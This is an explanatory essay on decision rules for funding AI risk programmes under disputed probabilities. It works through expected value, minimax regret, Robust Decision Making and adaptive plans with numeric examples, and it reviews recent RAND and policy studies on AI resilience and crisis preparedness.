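Instead, the funder could give A $90 million this year and spend $10 million on a small pilot of B. A removes 9 basis points and the pilot removes 0.75 on average. If the pilot's result predicts whether B works with 80 percent accuracy, next year's money removes 0.6 × 12.5, or 7.5. The total is 17.25 basis points, so the pilot is worthwhile even though waiting with the whole budget was not. If the pilot is uninformative, the funder loses only a quarter of a basis point.

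Pilots work well for training schemes, technical research and company practices that a funder can try on a small scale. They reveal less about a treaty, which can't be tested with only a few of the states involved, or about a research centre that achieves nothing below a minimum size. Pilots also take scarce staff time, so a funder with hundreds of proposals can't pilot them all and should favour those where a plausible result would change the decision on a large later grant. Deciding in advance which results would lead to more money makes it harder to renew a disappointing project out of habit.

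## How can one choose when the probabilities are disputed?

Pilots and studies take time, so a funder may have to commit money while forecasters still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. The funder can then use a decision rule that doesn't require agreed probabilities, or redesign the options so that the disagreement matters less.

### One table, three choices

Suppose a funder can pay for one of three programmes. A fast programme builds monitoring tools, a slow one builds a research field, and a resilience programme helps hospitals, power grids and other services withstand AI accidents and attacks. The table shows how many basis points of risk each would remove if advanced AI arrives early, if it arrives late and companies use the results, and if it arrives late and they don't.

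| Programme | Early | Late, results used | Late, results ignored | Expected value at 70/20/10 percent | Largest regret | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 12 | 8 | 6 | **10.6** | 22 | 6 |
| Slow | 0 | 30 | 10 | 7.0 | **12** | 0 |
| Resilience | 7 | 14 | 9 | 8.6 | 16 | **7** |

Someone who gives the three scenarios probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent should choose the fast programme, which has the highest expected value.

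If the parties can't agree on probabilities, they could use minimax regret, which means choosing the option with the lowest maximum regret. Regret is how far an option falls short of the best one available in the same scenario. If AI arrives late and companies use the results, the fast programme removes 8 basis points and the slow one 30, so the fast one has a regret of 22. The slow programme has a maximum regret of 12, the lowest of the three, so the parties would choose it under this rule.

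A more cautious funder could compare only the worst results and choose resilience, which removes at least 7 basis points in every scenario. But the fast programme's worst result is only one point lower. If someone added a scenario where resilience removed 5 points and the fast programme 6, the choice would change, however improbable that scenario was.

If the funder can scale the programmes in proportion to their budgets, a mixture has a lower maximum regret than any of them alone. Putting two thirds of the money into the slow programme and one third into the fast one removes 4, 22.7 or 8.7 basis points, and the maximum regret is 8 basis points. Minimax regret can therefore justify spreading money across programmes even when returns don't diminish.

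### An option that changes the choice without being chosen

Now add a crash programme that removes 28 basis points if AI arrives early and nothing otherwise.

| Programme | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 22 | 22 |
| Slow | **12** | 28 |
| Resilience | 16 | **21** |
| Crash | – | 30 |

With the crash programme on the list, the best option in the early scenario removes 28 basis points instead of 12. The slow programme achieves nothing in that scenario, so its largest regret rises to 28, and minimax regret now favours resilience. The funder rejects the crash programme because it has the largest regret of all, but adding it has changed the choice between two other programmes.

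Critics say a choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third that the funder rejects, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Someone who preferred resilience could add the crash programme to the list just to change the result. Lists of AI interventions are especially easy to manipulate this way, because the division into separate entries is partly arbitrary.

Defenders answer that the new option is relevant because it shows how much the funder could achieve if AI arrived early, so choosing the slow programme now means giving up a larger opportunity. Critics can reply that the slow and resilience programmes still remove exactly as much risk as before in every scenario. That reply is strong if the aim is to reduce risk, and weaker if the funder will later have to justify the choice to people who ask what else was possible. In either case, the funder should settle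 the list of feasible options before calculating, then check whether removing any rejected option changes the result.

Analysts can use regret for some uncertainties and averages for others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks climate policies across 100 model structures. It averages over uncertain numbers within each structure and uses minimax regret only across the structures, where experts have no consensus on the probabilities. The result favours faster emissions cuts.

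### Running the analysis backward

Researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) around the turn of the millennium. They start with a plan and look for the conditions under which it fails, rather than looking for the best plan given a forecast. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a Southern California water agency whose 2005 plan relied on more groundwater and recycled water but ignored climate change.

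First, analysts and decision-makers agree on goals, options and uncertainties. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original estimate.

Next, a computer model runs the plan through many combinations of assumptions. The water plan failed in nearly 120 of 200 cases.

The analysts then look for what the failures have in common. Three conditions had to occur together: at least 10 percent less rain and snow, at least 3 percent less of it soaking into the ground, and larger climate effects on imported water than expected.

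Finally, they revise the plan and compare the new versions. The agency chose a version with more recycling, more storage and regular updates, which failed in only 25 cases. Another version removed almost all the failures but would have been harder to carry out.

The agency won support for the new plan even from customers who doubted climate change. They only had to agree that the plan should still work under the dangerous conditions, not that those conditions were likely.

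RDM can also show that an argument depends on one weak assumption. In 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew federal terrorism insurance, two government agencies estimated that the insurance would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the insurance would save taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about such payments.

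The funder in the example can similarly ask how likely an early arrival must be for the fast programme to beat the slow one. If the two late scenarios keep their two-to-one odds, the threshold is 57 percent. People who disagree about the exact probability can still agree on the choice if their estimates are all on the same side of that threshold.

### Plans that change course

An adaptive plan specifies what to do now, which signposts to watch, and what to do if one of them appears. For example, the water agency would compare expected supply and demand every five years, and take further measures if the gap exceeded a preset limit. Adding these updates to the original plan, without otherwise changing its early steps, cut failures from nearly 120 to about 30.

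Suppose the AI funder starts the slow programme but keeps a monitoring team ready to take over the money if AI research speeds up sharply. If this plan removes 8, 28 and 8 basis points in the three scenarios, it beats the three original programmes by every rule in the first table, so the funder no longer has to choose between the rules. Its expected value is 12, its largest regret is 4 and its worst result is 8.

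However, the plan works only if the warning comes in time and somebody acts on it. If that happens half the time, the plan removes 4 basis points on average in the early scenario. Its expected value falls to 9.2, below the fast programme's 10.6, and its worst result is below resilience's 7.

There are reasons to doubt that people will act. In July 2026, Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* brought together 46 leaders from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations. Some proposed triggers that would automatically expand unemployment insurance, but others objected that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis. Companies can also change their commitments. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's latest safety policy makes any slowdown depend on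 verifiable measures by its rivals.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry where companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would use. They could also post bonds and lose them if they failed to act. Bonds would make promises more credible, but a badly chosen trigger could still cause false alarms or miss real harm.

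### Ranking with a set of probabilities

People who can't agree on one probability may still agree on a range. For example, they might all accept that the chance of an early arrival is between 20 and 70 percent, with the late scenarios still at two-to-one odds.

| Programme | Expected value if early arrival is 20% likely | Expected value if it is 70% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| Slow | 18.7 | 7.0 |
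| Resilience | 11.3 | 8.6 |

One option clearly ranks above another if its expected value is higher under every probability in the set. For example, a fourth programme worth 4, 12 and 11 would beat resilience in the last scenario, but the funder can drop it because its expected value is lower than resilience's throughout the range. None of the three original programmes beats another throughout the range, so this rule does not rank them. If everyone agreed that an early arrival was at most 55 percent likely, the slow programme would beat both of the others.

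The plausible ranges for AI interventions are much wider, so most pairs among the hundreds proposed would remain unranked unless both options depended on the same disputed number.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines rules for choosing among the options that remain. The Maximal rule permits any option that no other option beats under every probability, so it permits all three programmes. The Liberal rule permits only options that are best under at least one probability, which excludes resilience. But a funder who picks the option with the highest minimum expected value would choose resilience, at 8.6. Mogensen and Thorstad object that these rules give one or two extreme probabilities too much influence, even when most of the others favour a different option.

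RDM researchers often look instead for an option that does well enough over as much of the range as possible. Which option that is depends on the minimum the funder sets. With a minimum of 8.5 basis points, resilience does well enough over the whole range and the slow programme over 87 percent of it. With a minimum of 10, the slow programme does well enough over 74 percent of the range and resilience over less than half.

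Measuring shares of the range in this way counts every value from 20 to 70 percent equally, which may bring back the probabilities that RDM was meant to avoid. A funder who treated those values as equally likely would in effect put the chance of an early arrival at their average, 45 percent, and could simply choose the slow programme for its higher expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the reply that no value in the set is the true probability, so counting them isn't the same as judging how likely each is to be true. They find this reply harder to maintain when analysts count possible futures, because exactly one of those will happen.

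Choosing which futures to consider also implicitly weights them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios in a US national planning exercise involved terrorism. Counting the scenarios in which each capability was useful would therefore have favoured counterterrorism, even though nobody had assigned probabilities. Likewise, the water plan's failure in 120 of 200 cases doesn't mean it had a 60 percent chance of failing.

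In a discussion of climate policy cited by Mogensen and Thorstad, the philosopher John Broome argues that decision-makers should still maximize expected value: "do your best with probabilities and values". This always gives an answer, but a small change in the best guess can reverse it. Mogensen and Thorstad note that robust decision making (RDM) is too new for anyone to have seen how its long-term recommendations turn out, so its record doesn't settle the dispute.

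### Are we clueless about the long run?

Some philosophers worry that we have no idea whether our actions do more good than harm over the very long run, a problem they call cluelessness. Some unforeseeable effects are easy to set aside. For example, leaving home a minute later might change who meets whom for generations, but we have no reason to expect the results to be better or worse than if we had left on time.

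AI interventions are harder, because there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. A law that slows AI development in one country could give safety researchers more time, or it could let a less careful country take the lead. Either effect might last for centuries. In an example from Rethink Priorities, work on making AI safe is worth much less if a nuclear war is coming soon, and much more if safe AI would make such a war less likely.

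Suppose programme A does 10 units of good in the near term and programme B does 5, but the expected long-run effect of each could be anywhere from −100 to +100, depending on which probabilities one accepts. If both have the same long-run effect, it cancels out and A is better. If their long-run effects could differ, neither programme beats the other, or doing nothing, under every set of probabilities.

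One response is ambiguity aversion, which means preferring options whose probabilities rest on good evidence. This favours interventions with measurable near-term effects, but it doesn't show that their long-run effects are better. Rethink Priorities estimated how uncertainty grows over time, and says the result may justify giving less weight to estimates that reach further into the future. That helps a funder who starts with a definite view of how large long-run effects usually are, but a clueless funder may not have one.

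A funder who wants to prevent human extinction has a partial answer, because humanity's survival is a long-run effect with a clear direction. The funder still has to judge that the future is worth having and that the intervention lowers the risk.

### Few AI studies use numbers

Very few studies test AI policies quantitatively across many scenarios. The clearest example is *Managing AI's Economic Future*, a RAND study in which Sytsma (2025) tested 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of scenarios. Sytsma distinguishes policies that encourage companies to replace more human work from policies that improve the work machines already do. Every top-performing package included strong incentives for improving existing automation, whether the goal was growth or less inequality.

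The study measured income growth and inequality, so making an AI catastrophe more likely would not count against a package. It also describes the share of scenarios in which a policy succeeds as a probability, the step that worries Mogensen and Thorstad.

A second RAND study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), estimates that giving up the development of autonomous AI through 2045 would be worthwhile only if benefits outside the model, such as safety, were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times existing annual GDP. Readers can use this estimate to calculate how large a reduction in risk would justify giving it up. Someone who valued avoiding a catastrophe at 100 years of GDP, and counted no other benefits, would need to believe that giving it up lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points.

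*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) uses a search algorithm to look for good combinations of policy measures. For political manipulation, 31 possible measures make about two billion combinations. The algorithm scores combinations on cost, public support and a language model's estimate of how much they would reduce the harm, but it tests them against only three short stories about the future. With equal weight on all three criteria, it picks a few cheap and popular measures, but it picks many more when reducing harm has priority.

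The closest example for the chance of catastrophe itself is Gan's model, which compares rules for dividing one laboratory's compute under 13 assumptions about safety research. Nobody has made such a comparison for a broad list of AI risk interventions, which would require a model of how each one affects the risk. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) uses an easier method that needs no such model. This involves imagining AI becoming more capable step by step until a university's existing policies fail.

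Other RAND work makes a qualitative case for robust strategies. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that it is dangerous for states to believe that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work, will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on how the Cold War nuclear rivalry became more stable, they recommend making the US AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster and keep options open whatever course AI takes, rather than to win or slow the race to AGI.

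Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes an economic case for resilience. Jackson describes four futures in which AI brings large benefits but also frequent accidents of varying cost and reach. A country that was slower to build advanced AI could still end up ahead if it lost less to these accidents, and resilience becomes more valuable as they get worse. But all four futures lie between radical abundance and human extinction, so they don't test whether resilience would help in the worst cases.

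*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, rather than threats of preventive war. These authors agree on resilience but haven't compared its cost-effectiveness with that of other interventions. Frelinger and Mueller's military preparations could also backfire if a rival took them as a sign that the race was speeding up.

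### Is anything good in every scenario?

A measure that helps whatever happens can still use money that would do more good elsewhere. People often recommend such "no-regret" measures, and the resilience programme in the first table is one. It removes at least 7 basis points in every scenario, but it isn't the best choice in any of them, and its regret reaches 16.

Claims that a measure helps everywhere can also be wrong. Partnership on AI asked participants which actions would work in both a slow and a fast AI future. Those discussing the United States generally gave priority to training workers in both futures. Those discussing the rest of the world were more likely to see training as useful mainly in the slow future, and preferred public investment and social protection in the fast one. Many participants also felt that perhaps none of the proposals would be enough for the fast future.

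Mengesha and colleagues tested such claims more systematically. They collected 28 crisis scenarios involving loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only familiar scenarios, they defined each type of crisis by three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios matching every combination. They then listed 65 capabilities a government might need and rated 13 of them.

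Mobilizing institutions, one of the 13 capabilities, was among the leaders by nearly every rule the researchers tried, including how often a capability would help without serious side effects. But when they counted only scenarios where a capability would decide the outcome, mobilizing institutions fell to 4 percent, or about one scenario in 28. Containing AI systems already in use rose to 32 percent, or about nine in 28, the highest score. The researchers made the ratings themselves, at most two per capability, and don't hold strongly to the results.

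Mobilization may also do little good without other capabilities. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government that could assemble the right officials but couldn't shut down a system might still fail. And if a government were using AI to seize power, a stronger ability to mobilize institutions could make things worse.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and checking which companies and foreign regulators would take part in a response. These steps cost little and would save time in many crises, so a government can take them without first agreeing on probabilities. A large permanent crisis agency would be harder to justify without that agreement, because its budget could pay for containment tools or safety research instead.
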